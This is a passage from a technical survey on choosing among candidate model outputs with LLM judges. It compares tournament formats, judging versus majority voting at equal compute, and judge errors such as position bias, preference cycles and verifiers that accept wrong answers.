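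In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips. The model made eight attempts at each request, and a judge compared them in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. The model produced one attempt, the anchor, by always choosing the most probable next token. In the format with the fewest matches, the judge compared each of the other seven attempts only with the anchor. Seeded single elimination starts with those seven matches, ranks the attempts by the results, and then runs a knockout in which the highest seed meets the lowest. It takes 14 matches in total, as many as double elimination.

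| Format used in training | Matches among 8 attempts | Win rate of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The win rate is the share of cases, excluding ties, in which two language models preferred the trained model's plan to a strong commercial model's plan. Seeded elimination came within half a point of the round robin's win rate with half as many matches. Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeding preserves the ranking better than a second chance does, because a random draw can pair two strong attempts early.

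The evidence for this is fairly weak. With 250 test requests, chance could move each win rate by about three points, which is more than the gap between seeding and double elimination. The ranking of the formats also varied by task. When the task was comparing means of transport, the model trained with double elimination won 33.7% of the time, and the one trained with seeding won 22.9%. The comparison doesn't include single elimination without seeding, so it can't show how much the seeding added.

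Training also needs a good ranking of all eight attempts, because each place earns a different reward, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst. In best-of-N, only first place matters. Seeding can keep two strong candidates apart, but a lone correct candidate still has to win all its matches.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the whole knockout instead. The model writes eight research reports per question, and each report earns a point for every match it wins. The table gives the number of judge calls per question, the total training time, and the trained model's score on a benchmark of research reports after one pass through the data. The pointwise row averages five methods.

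| Source of the reward | Judge calls | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | 8 | 11.5 hours | 39.0 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 hours | 42.4 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 hours | 51.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.3 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 hours | 46.3 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.3 |

The number of calls was a poor guide to how long the calls took. One knockout used fewer calls than pointwise scoring, but training with it took five times as long. Waiting for earlier rounds can't be the only reason, because comparing all pairs took longest even though none of its matches depended on earlier results.

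Three knockouts beat a round robin by six points with a quarter fewer calls. But the order changed after a second training pass, when three knockouts scored 47.8, the round robin 50.6 and four knockouts 55.0. Each score also comes from a single training run, so the results are too unstable to show that repeated knockouts are better than a round robin.

Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026), in *WATERFALL*, used tournaments to choose among reward programs, which are code that scores an agent's behaviour in a game or robot simulation. They trained agents with each of ten programs, and a judge compared images of the agents' behaviour. The paper tests a round robin, a Swiss tournament of up to five rounds, and a format called KoH. The name presumably stands for "king of the hill", in which the current winner stays on to meet the next challenger. KoH takes the candidates in random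 order and produces a champion after nine matches. If it works as the name suggests, the first candidate must win all nine matches to become champion, while the last must win only one.

To isolate the format, the researchers had the judge rank the same recorded runs in all three ways, at two points in training. The matches and costs are totals for both:

| Format | Matches | Cost | First place, early in training | First place, later in training |
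|---|---|---|---|---|
| KoH | 18 | $2.97 | A failed agent | A successful agent |
| Swiss | 49 | $8.48 | A failed agent, same as round robin | A successful agent, same as round robin |
| Round robin | 90 | $15.40 | A failed agent | A successful agent |

Early in training, all ten agents failed, so there was no successful agent to choose. Later, two succeeded, and all three formats ranked one of them first. The Swiss tournament produced the same top three as the round robin at 55% of the cost. KoH ranked both successful agents in its top two, but passed on only one as an example for revising the other programs.

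Triantafyllidis and colleagues call KoH brittle mainly because it did worse than the Swiss tournament when each format guided further training. The process stopped after two assessments with the Swiss tournament. With KoH, it took six, used more resources in total and still produced a weaker agent. KoH may therefore be a poor way to keep a varied group of strong candidates, but the test is little evidence that it picks a worse winner.

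Swiss pairing also did well in *HumorRank* (2026), which ranks nine language models by how funny their writing is. With 12 of the 36 possible pairs per prompt, two judges' rankings agreed almost as closely as with all 36 (a rank correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.89). With eight pairs, the correlation fell to 0.81. These rankings combine results from many prompts, so one mistaken verdict matters much less than when choosing an answer to a single question.

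### Reading many candidates at once

A judge can also read all the candidate solutions together and name the best. In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) did this with reasoning models that had no special training for the task. They prompted the models to group the solutions by final answer, look for contradictions between the groups, check the remaining solutions, and end with the number of the best one.

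The context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, limits how many solutions a judge can compare together. QwQ-32B's window is 40,960 tokens, which must also hold the judge's own reasoning. If the reasoning gets half of that, 16 solutions get 1,280 tokens each, but a reasoning model may write many thousands of tokens before it answers. Toshniwal and colleagues therefore showed the judge summaries of the solutions, written by another model. In early tests, they had found no significant benefit from including the full reasoning.

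Even with summaries, more than about 16 candidates were hard to fit in one prompt, so GenSelect runs a knockout in groups for larger pools. With 64 candidates, the judge picks a winner from each of four groups of 16, then chooses among the four winners. This takes five calls over two rounds, compared with 63 calls over six rounds for a pairwise knockout.

The researchers tried several group sizes on 256 problems from the AIME and HMMT competitions, with QwQ-32B as both generator and judge:

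| Candidates per call | Calls | Rounds | Summaries read | Accuracy | Accuracy, vote of eight tournaments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 6 | 126 | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 21 | 3 | 84 | 72.6% | 73.0% |
| 8 | 9 | 2 | 72 | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| 16 | 5 | 2 | 68 | 72.1% | 73.4% |

Group size made almost no difference to accuracy, but the knockout between pairs used more than twelve times as many calls as groups of 16. When the same model judged each solution separately, it reached 69.1%, slightly above majority voting at 68.4%. The tournaments' extra three points seem to come from comparing each solution with others, whether one or fifteen at a time. All of these methods scored well below the 85.2% that a perfect selector would have reached.

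The best results took many more calls. With 64 candidates from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1-0528, majority voting scored 84.0% and GenSelect scored 87.1%. For the GenSelect score, the judge repeated the tournament 32 times with the solutions in different orders, and the most common answer won. With groups of eight, this comes to 288 calls.

A small model can learn to select well. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for picking a correct solution. The mathematics training used 37,000 problems that the same model solved less than half the time. Each prompt held between 2 and 16 of its solutions, of which at least one but no more than half were correct. The table shows how well different selectors chose among eight candidates from the untrained model:

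| Rule for choosing | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 37.9% | 25.0% | 33.5% |
| Majority voting | 52.6% | 25.0% | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 38.3% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on mathematics | 54.2% | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 55.4% | 38.8% | 41.2% |
| Perfect selector | 60.0% | 53.3% | 45.6% |

Before training, the small model was barely better than random choice. After training, it nearly matched a model about five times its size on mathematics, but not on code. Training it on code instead raised its LiveCodeBench score only to 36.8%, perhaps partly because some faulty programs pass the unit tests, which makes the reward less reliable.

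The training also helped when the solutions were better than those the selector could write itself. With candidates from Qwen3-8B, the selector scored 78.3% on AIME 2025, the same as Qwen3-8B choosing among its own solutions, while voting scored 76.7%. The 1.6-point difference is less than one of the 30 questions, but on HMMT the selector scored six points higher than voting. If the selector writes about as much as one solution, choosing among eight takes about 3% of the compute used to write them, not counting the compute for reading them.

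### Whether to verify at all

Compute used to run a judge could instead generate more candidates for a majority vote. Most comparisons described so far gave every method the same number of candidates and didn't count the judge's compute. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared using a judge with majority voting at the same total compute.

They used one model to write solutions and to verify them, so the cost is proportional to the tokens it writes. With S solutions, V rationales for each, and rationales λ times as long as a solution, the cost is

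C = S × (1 + λV)

measured in solutions. Their fine-tuned verifier had λ = 2. Checking 16 solutions with 32 rationales each therefore costs 16 × 65 = 1,040, and the fair comparison is with a vote among 1,040 solutions.

On MATH problems, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the verifier with 32 rationales matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. Once Singhi and colleagues counted the cost of the rationales, it needed 8 times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. They found the same pattern with other models and tests:

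| Model and verifier | Test | Compute to match voting | Compute to beat voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8 times | 128 times, for 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times, for almost double the score |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64 times | 512 times, for 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4 times | 64 times, for 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times, for 2.5% |

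The ratios are large partly because voting stops improving early. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, it levelled off at around 128 solutions. Until then, generating more solutions is a better use of compute than verifying them. After that, higher accuracy requires verification or a better generator. Verification helped most on hard problems, where it scored up to 30% higher than voting in relative terms.

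Anyone who does verify has to divide the budget between solutions and rationales. With too few solutions, there may be no correct one to find, and with too few rationales, the verifier may miss it. Singhi and colleagues tried up to 128 of each and fitted curves to the best combination at every budget:

best S ∝ C^0.57 and best V ∝ C^0.39

With ten times the compute, it is therefore best to sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and write about 2.5 times as many rationales for each. The rule comes from an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH. The researchers found the same tendency with other models, but the exact exponents may differ.

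Their verifier judged each solution separately, which takes a lot of compute. The same calculation applies to other formats if we replace S × V with the number of judge calls. For 16 solutions, and rationales twice as long as a solution, generating all the solutions and rationales takes as much compute as generating 48 solutions with one pointwise rationale each, 76 with a knockout in both orders, 496 with a round robin in both orders, and 18 with a single GenSelect call. These figures leave out the tokens read, and a judge may write more when it has 16 solutions to discuss. Even so, at equal compute, GenSelect has to beat a vote among far fewer solutions than the other formats do.

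The GenSelect paper tests something close to this. It compares a majority vote among 2N solutions with N solutions and N runs of the selector:

| Model | N | Vote among 2N solutions | N solutions and N selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4 | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8 | 84.4% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 16 | 84.4% | 87.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 8 | 66.8% | 69.5% |
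| QwQ-32B | 16 | 68.0% | 71.9% |

Selection won in five of the six cases, at a budget where Singhi and colleagues would have recommended voting. The budgets match only approximately, because the comparison counts runs instead of tokens and leaves out the compute used to write the summaries. Selection also takes longer, since it can't start until the solutions are finished.

Combining a small discriminative verifier with the vote also reduces compute. Montgomery and colleagues measured the compute a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used to write 32 solutions to an AIME problem. Checking each solution once with a generative verifier of the same size took over 50% more compute than writing them all. Using a discriminative verifier instead added only 2% to the compute for writing the solutions, largely because it had 1.5 billion parameters.

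On its own, the small verifier did harm. Choosing its highest-scoring solution gave 60.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 66.6% for majority voting. Adding up the scores of all the solutions that share an answer, and returning the answer with the highest total, gave 68.8%. A second rule did about as well, at 69.1%. It averages the scores for each answer and subtracts a penalty for answers with little support:

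value of an answer = average score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1)

where n is the number of solutions that share the answer. With 32 candidates, a single solution with a score of 0.99 ends up at about 0.12, while an answer shared by ten solutions with an average score of 0.6 ends up at about 0.44. The penalty protects against the occasional wrong solution that gets a very high score.

With enough compute, the generative verifier outperformed these combined rules. When it checked each solution twice, it began to outperform them at about the compute needed to generate 35 solutions, so the verifier that uses less compute has an advantage only at fairly small budgets.

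*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* revisits the question in late 2026, using 100 GPQA questions. Its verifier certified an answer to about a third of them. Voting among eight samples generated about as many tokens, and it can be equally selective if it answers only when enough samples agree. The vote answered 35 questions and got 29 right (83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 67% to 92%). Too few questions were answered to show that either method was better, or that the two were equally good.

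## Errors that arise in side-by-side comparison

Showing a judge two candidates together helps it find where they disagree, but also introduces errors that separate scoring can't produce. The verdict may depend on which candidate comes first, and verdicts on different pairs may contradict one another. A judge may also favor a certain style or share a misconception with the generator. These last two problems also affect separate scoring, but in a knockout, a single wrong candidate that benefits from either one can eliminate every correct candidate it meets.

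### Position bias

Researchers measure position bias by having the judge compare each pair once in each order. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different candidate when the order is reversed. Another common measure is how far the first position's share of wins departs from 50%. This can be near zero even for a judge that flips often, if it favours the first position in some pairs and the second in others.

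Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. On the general requests of MT-Bench, the first position's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 points for the small Qwen3-8B. Swapping the order of the answers changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Repeating the comparisons in the same order wouldn't have revealed Qwen3-8B's position bias, because it almost always repeated its verdicts.

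Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, but judges that reason at length also flip, changing their choice when the order is swapped. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used experiment plans from published machine-learning papers. A language model inserted one methodological flaw into a copy of each plan, typically changing 2% of the text, and judges had to pick the sounder plan in each of 1,858 pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, was right about 66% of the time in a single order but only 43% of the time in both orders, and it flipped on 47% of the pairs. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, were right in both orders on 78% to 79% of pairs and flipped on roughly one pair in six.

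When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its reasoning in that order correctly explained the planted flaw 92% of the time, according to another model that checked it, so these correct answers were mostly not lucky guesses. The judge could find the flaw but excused or overlooked it when the order changed. Most models with such split results tended to be right when the sound plan came first.

Position bias matters most in a bracket if the software always puts the upper candidate first in the prompt. Suppose that swapping the order changes a judge's verdict as often as it changed Opus 4.6's, and that the judge always favours the first position in those cases. A correct candidate would win 90% of its matches when it comes first and 43% when it comes second. Over four rounds, a lone correct candidate would win the tournament 66% of the time from the top of the bracket and 3% of the time from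 the bottom. Most matches are probably easier to judge than the pairs Opus 4.6 was tested on, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed the easiest ones.

### Why close pairs flip more

A small change to the Bradley-Terry model explains why position matters more when candidates are close. Suppose the judge adds a fixed bonus of 1 to the first candidate's score. If the two candidates are equally good, the first wins 73% of the time. If one scores 3 higher before the bonus, it wins 98% of the time from the first position and 88% from the second.

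Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six judges compare school texts for readability and found that presentation order mattered more when the two texts were close in difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini kept its choice after the order was swapped in 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. The direction of the bias also changed with the task. When swapping the order changed the same model's choice, it had favored the text shown first in 97% of cases on readability, but the text shown second in 97% of cases on student essays. A correction estimated on one task could therefore make results worse on another. The strength of the bias also varies between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), where three judges compared summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary was shown second in both orders 794 times and whichever was shown first once, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash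 did so 68 and 38 times.

Candidates for best-of-N usually come from one generator, so many of the matches will be close. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions. The judges were about three times as inconsistent when all six answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash as when they came from six models of very different ability. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

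These flips do little harm when both solutions are correct, but they do as much as any other mistake when one is wrong. Brocai and Becker argue that the harm is small because swapping two texts of nearly equal quality barely changes a ranking. But two solutions can look almost the same and differ in one sign that makes one of them wrong, just as the nearly identical experiment plans differed in one flaw.

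### Asking in both orders

The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and toss a coin if the verdicts disagree. This treats both candidates equally, but it doesn't make the average verdict more accurate than asking once in a random order:

accuracy = share right in both orders + ½ × share right in exactly one order

For Opus 4.6, that is 43% plus half of 47%, or about 66%, the same as with a single call. The second call does show which matches are uncertain, so the user can devote more compute to those. Settling them by coin toss instead doubles the number of calls without raising expected accuracy.

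Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders can work better than using only its verdicts. If the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65%, which favours A even though the two verdicts disagree. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that averaging reduced contradictory preferences by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo, compared with using a random order. It didn't help the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose averages were usually near 50%. Many companies don't reveal these probabilities, and a judge that reasons before giving its verdict often produces values so close to 0 or 1 that averaging adds little.

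*PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that swapping the order of the two candidates did not eliminate the advantage of being shown first. DeepSeek-R1 compared long counselling sessions that different models had held with simulated clients. Although it judged each pair in both orders, the session shown first won 56.8% of the comparisons and the second won 37.5%. The researchers then cut the sessions into stages and interleaved them: A's first stage, B's first, B's second, A's second, and so on. The split narrowed to 47.4% against 46.0%.

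Despite the first result, swapping treated the models equally. Each session appeared once in each position, so the advantage cancelled out between models, but swapping can't change how often the first position wins. The 19-point gap implies that the order affected the verdict in at least 19% of the pairs, and for those pairs swapping doesn't show which session was better. Interleaving reduces the bias itself, at least on average. It suits sessions that follow the same script, but two solutions to a mathematics problem may take different routes, with no matching stages to put side by side.

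Scoring each candidate alone removes position bias, but it can reduce accuracy more than the bias does. When Ebadian and colleagues had judges score each plan separately three times, every judge was 4 to 19 points less accurate than with a single comparison. Opus 4.6, which had the strongest position bias, had the smallest drop.

### Circular preferences

When a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the draw can decide the knockout. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, loses to all three:

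| First-round matches | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, C against D | A against C | C |
| A against C, B against D | C against B | B |
| B against C, A against D | B against A | A |

Whichever candidate meets D in the first round wins the tournament. *The Role of Degrees and Acyclic Neighborhoods* (2026) studies the deliberate version of this, the tournament fixing problem, in which an organiser who knows every result in advance looks for a draw that makes a chosen player win. A round robin would leave A, B and C tied on two wins each, though in a larger pool their results against other candidates may separate them.

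A cycle does harm only if it includes both correct and incorrect candidates. If only A is correct, the judge was right to prefer A to B and wrong to prefer C to A. Any mixed cycle of three contains exactly one wrong verdict between a correct and an incorrect candidate, so comparison accuracy already reflects that mistake. The draw determines whether the mistake leads the tournament to select an incorrect candidate.

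Estimates of how often cycles occur vary with the judge and the task:

- Xu and colleagues tested answers to general requests from groups of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were contradictory for 4.0% of the requests when the models differed clearly in ability and for 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were contradictory for 21% to 23%, whether the models were similar or not.
- In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which uses long answers to questions, the rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.
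- Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four older judges compare summaries for coherence and found cycles in 0.8% to 4.1% of groups of three. A judge choosing at random would produce them in 25%.

Even when few groups of three candidates form a cycle, many pools contain at least one cycle, because each pool has many such groups. Gupta and Kumar used eight summaries per document, which makes 56 groups of three, and between a third and half of the documents had at least one cycle. A pool of 16 candidates has 560 groups.

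Many cycles seem to come from close pairs and position bias. When Brocai and Becker had six judges compare each pair in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie, none of the judges produced a strict cycle. Most of the remaining inconsistencies were cases where A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. These aren't necessarily contradictions, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. But a knockout has to advance one solution from each match, and breaking ties with a coin toss can reintroduce cycles.

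In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) also trace most contradictions to ties. When they broke ties using the model's own probabilities instead of a coin toss, the rate of contradictions fell from 15.2% to 4.4% with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge.

Other cycles may reflect competing standards. Suppose a judge weighs correctness, clarity and brevity equally, and the candidates rank A, B, C on correctness, B, C, A on clarity, and C, A, B on brevity. Each ranking is consistent, yet A beats B on two standards, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that language models behave similarly, as a mixture of several consistent rankings.

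The choice of remedy depends partly on what causes the cycles. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles as random errors and filters out the verdicts involved, but warns that this can discard valid preferences where the cycles are genuine. More votes on the same question won't remove a cycle that comes from competing standards. Fixing the standard in advance should help more, and Feng and colleagues found some support for this. When the judge first wrote its own scoring guide for a question, flips within pairs fell by 16.1% and contradictions across the six answers fell by 11.0%.

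More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce comparison errors. Feng and colleagues saw only a minor improvement from it. Xu and colleagues found that written reasoning reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles, although they tested only judges from 2023. For problems with one right answer, a judge is less likely to apply competing standards if the prompt asks only about correctness. Still, cycles were uncommon in the aspect-wise tournaments, where the verifiers judged several aspects.

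### Length, style and the judge's own writing

Early judges often preferred longer answers, but this bias now seems small, at least with standard prompts. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, and for each one the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. They used one prompt and one set of general requests, and caution that other instructions might bring the bias back.

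Judges that reason before giving a verdict can still be misled by work that only looks rigorous. Ebadian and colleagues read the reasoning behind wrong verdicts and found that judges often identified the planted flaw but treated it as acceptable. One flawed plan let captions leak information about the right answers into the experiment. The judge called this a minor problem and preferred the plan because it disclosed the leak. Other judges accepted a flaw because it was common practice in the field, or repeated the plan's justification for it.

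More specific prompts corrected many of these errors. On 896 of the harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the prompt said that one plan contained a flaw, and better still when it named the type of flaw. A knockout can use the first hint whenever two solutions to a mathematics problem reach different final answers, much as PairJudge RM's prompt does. The second hint isn't normally available, because the user doesn't know the type of flaw.

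Training can also make a judge less sensitive to style. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on pairs in which a language model had improved or damaged one real quality of an answer, such as its accuracy. They also matched pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labelled each pair a tie. Neither answer addresses that question, so the model learns not to reward differences in length or format. This training raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%. These reward models output a score, so the gain may not carry over to judges that write out their reasoning.

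Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, matters mainly when several models supply the candidates. If the judge wrote every candidate, self-preference gives none of them an advantage. In a mixed pool, the judge's own solutions could win too many matches. A high win rate alone doesn't show bias, though, because a strong model's solutions may deserve to win more often. A fair test would use problems with known answers and compare how often the judge prefers its own wrong solution to another model's correct one with how often it makes the opposite mistake. Ebadian and colleagues leave open whether judges assess their own work as reliably as that of others.

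### A wrong answer that beats every other

Srivastava and colleagues point out that rare misleading features tend to show up when N is large. In a knockout, one candidate with such a feature can spoil the result. Suppose a generator gives a particular wrong answer in 5% of its samples, and the judge prefers it to every other candidate because both models share a misconception. This answer wins whenever it is in the pool, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95^N, or 56% with 16 candidates and 96% with 64.

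Suppose also that the judge is right about every other pair. If p is the generator's chance of a correct answer, the knockout succeeds when the pool contains at least one correct candidate and no copy of the persuasive wrong answer:

P(success) = 0.95^N − (0.95 − p)^N

| Candidates | Persuasive wrong answer in the pool | Success, p = 0.2 | Success, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 60% |
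| 2 | 10% | 34% | 78% |
| 4 | 19% | 50% | 80% |
| 8 | 34% | 56% | 66% |
| 16 | 56% | 43% | 44% |
| 32 | 81% | 19% | 19% |
| 64 | 96% | 4% | 4% |

Extra candidates help at first, because the pool becomes more likely to contain a correct answer. After that, they mostly raise the chance that the pool contains a wrong answer the judge reliably picks over correct ones. With 64 candidates, the knockout is far less accurate than a single sample, even when the generator is right 60% of the time.

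With p = 0.2, the persuasive answer makes up only one-sixteenth of all incorrect samples, so the judge is right in 94% of comparisons between a correct and an incorrect candidate and would score very well on an ordinary test. But this one answer violates the assumption about comparison accuracy that the knockout theory depends on.

If a judge consistently prefers a persuasive but wrong answer, repeated votes don't correct the mistake. A round robin doesn't help either, because that answer wins all its matches. Direct scoring also fails if the judge gives that answer the highest score.

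Majority voting avoids the problem here because only 5% of the samples share the wrong answer, so combining the judge with a vote can protect against it. Montgomery and colleagues' rule penalises rare answers. An answer with three supporters among 64 candidates loses 0.52 points, which reduces even a perfect score of 1 to 0.48. A correct answer with 13 supporters loses only 0.15, so it wins if its average score is at least 0.63. The same penalty would lower the score of a correct answer that only three candidates reached, the kind a verifier is supposed to pick out.

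### Judges from different model families

One reply is to use judges from different companies, which may not share the generator's misconceptions. The results of Ebadian and colleagues allow a rough test. They counted how many of three strong judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, were right in both orders on each pair. On average, each judge managed this on 69.4% of the pairs. The last column shows what to expect if all three were equally accurate and their errors were independent:

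| Judges right in both orders | Pairs observed | Pairs expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 963 | 622 |
| Two | 376 | 821 |
| One | 229 | 362 |
| None | 290 | 53 |

All three judges failed on the same pair more than five times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Faulty labels explain part of this. Human reviewers checked a sample of the 290 pairs that all three missed and considered 66% valid, which suggests that about 190 are real shared failures. That is still more than three times the expected number.

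At least two of the three judges were right on 72.1% of the pairs, compared with 77.7% if their errors had been independent. By this strict measure, a majority vote would have been less than three percentage points more accurate than the average single judge. Opus 5, a newer model, reached 77.9% alone. Feng and colleagues found that panels made verdicts up to 15% more consistent, but judges that share a misconception can consistently agree on the wrong answer.

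When one of the three judges failed on a pair, at least one of the other two also failed 78% of the time, so a majority vote would have corrected the other 22% of failures. If the same held for the persuasive wrong answer in the worked case, a panel would fix roughly a fifth of such problems and raise the average success rate with 64 candidates from 4% to about 25%. On the remaining problems, drawing more candidates would still make the result worse.

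## Wrong answers that verifiers accept

Wrong answers can do harm without beating every correct one. When most candidates are wrong, a verifier that accepts only a small share of the wrong ones can still accept more wrong answers than right ones.

Suppose a verifier judges each candidate alone and answers yes or no. It accepts correct candidates at rate t and incorrect ones at rate f, and the generator is right with probability p. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

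share correct = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this share is 69% on a problem that the generator solves 20% of the time. On a harder problem, with p = 0.02, it is only 16%, although the verifier is just as accurate. The same formula is simpler as odds:

odds that an accepted answer is correct = (t / f) × p / (1 − p)

When the verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by t/f, which is 9 here. With p = 0.02, the odds start at 1 to 49 and end at about 1 to 5. For 90% of accepted answers to be right on that problem, the verifier could accept only about 0.2% of the wrong ones.

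Some language-model judges are much less accurate than this. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested one on 450 hand-labelled runs of AI agents on simulated smartphone tasks. The judge accepted 83% of the successful runs, but only 53% of the runs it accepted were successful. It agreed with the labels 72% of the time, and these figures together imply that it accepted about a third of the failed runs. A verifier that also made exact checks of the agent's actions accepted 95% of the successful runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were successful.

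### Sampling until something passes

A user can keep drawing candidates until the verifier accepts one, but this doesn't raise the share in the formula. An accepted candidate has the same chance of being correct whether it came first or hundredth. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of success when the user draws N candidates and returns a random one of those accepted:

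P(success) = share correct × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

Here s = tp + f(1 − p) is the chance that the verifier accepts a candidate. With p = 0.02 and 100 candidates, the pool contains a correct answer 87% of the time, but the returned answer is correct only 16% of the time.

Asking for more verdicts helps only if it raises t/f. Iyengar compared a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a judge picked at random from a group of eight. On GPQA, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, and the success rate with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points. On MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, the success rate barely changed.

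A weak generator therefore can't always catch up with a strong one by sampling more. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this on two sets of short programming problems. It used the original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. For some models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so even unlimited sampling couldn't have closed the gap. Problems with poor tests caused most of the effect.

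Iyengar's measurements on the same kind of problem seem to contradict this. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Both results can hold because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, and the tests accept every correct program. Then about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. So f also depends on the generator, and a value measured on one model's mistakes may not apply to another's.

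More attempts can also do harm when a wrong answer is worse than none. Suppose a correct program scores 1, a wrong one scores −c, and no answer scores 0. Returning an accepted program is then worthwhile only if the share of accepted programs that are correct is above c / (1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. With this penalty, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even when computation was free. Easy problems usually pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where p is low and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. For some models, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose only slowly, so a higher limit was worthwhile when the penalty was small.

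An answer accepted only after many rejections is therefore more likely to be wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If one candidate in 10 passes, about 9% of the accepted answers are wrong, and if one in 50 passes, about half are. If the generator never produces a correct answer, about one candidate in 100 still passes, and every accepted answer is wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts found more wrong answers among those that the verifier had accepted only after many samples, and language-model judges underestimated the problem.

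### Choosing the highest score

Direct best-of-N scoring can also fail as the pool of candidates grows, because each extra candidate is another chance to draw a wrong answer with an unusually high score. The result then depends less on the verifier's average accuracy and more on its accuracy on the highest-scoring answers.

Take the same verifier with p = 0.2, and suppose that it gives every candidate a low, high or top score:

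| Score | Correct candidates with this score | Incorrect candidates with this score | Share correct at this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 90% | 3% |
| High | 89% | 9% | 71% |
| Top | 1% | 1% | 20% |

If it accepts everything above a low score, it accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of incorrect ones, as before. The next table compares that rule with returning the highest score, when ties are broken at random:

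| Candidates | Random choice among accepted | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 20% |
| 4 | 48% | 49% |
| 16 | 69% | 63% |
| 64 | 69% | 47% |
| 256 | 69% | 24% |
| 1,024 | 69% | 20% |

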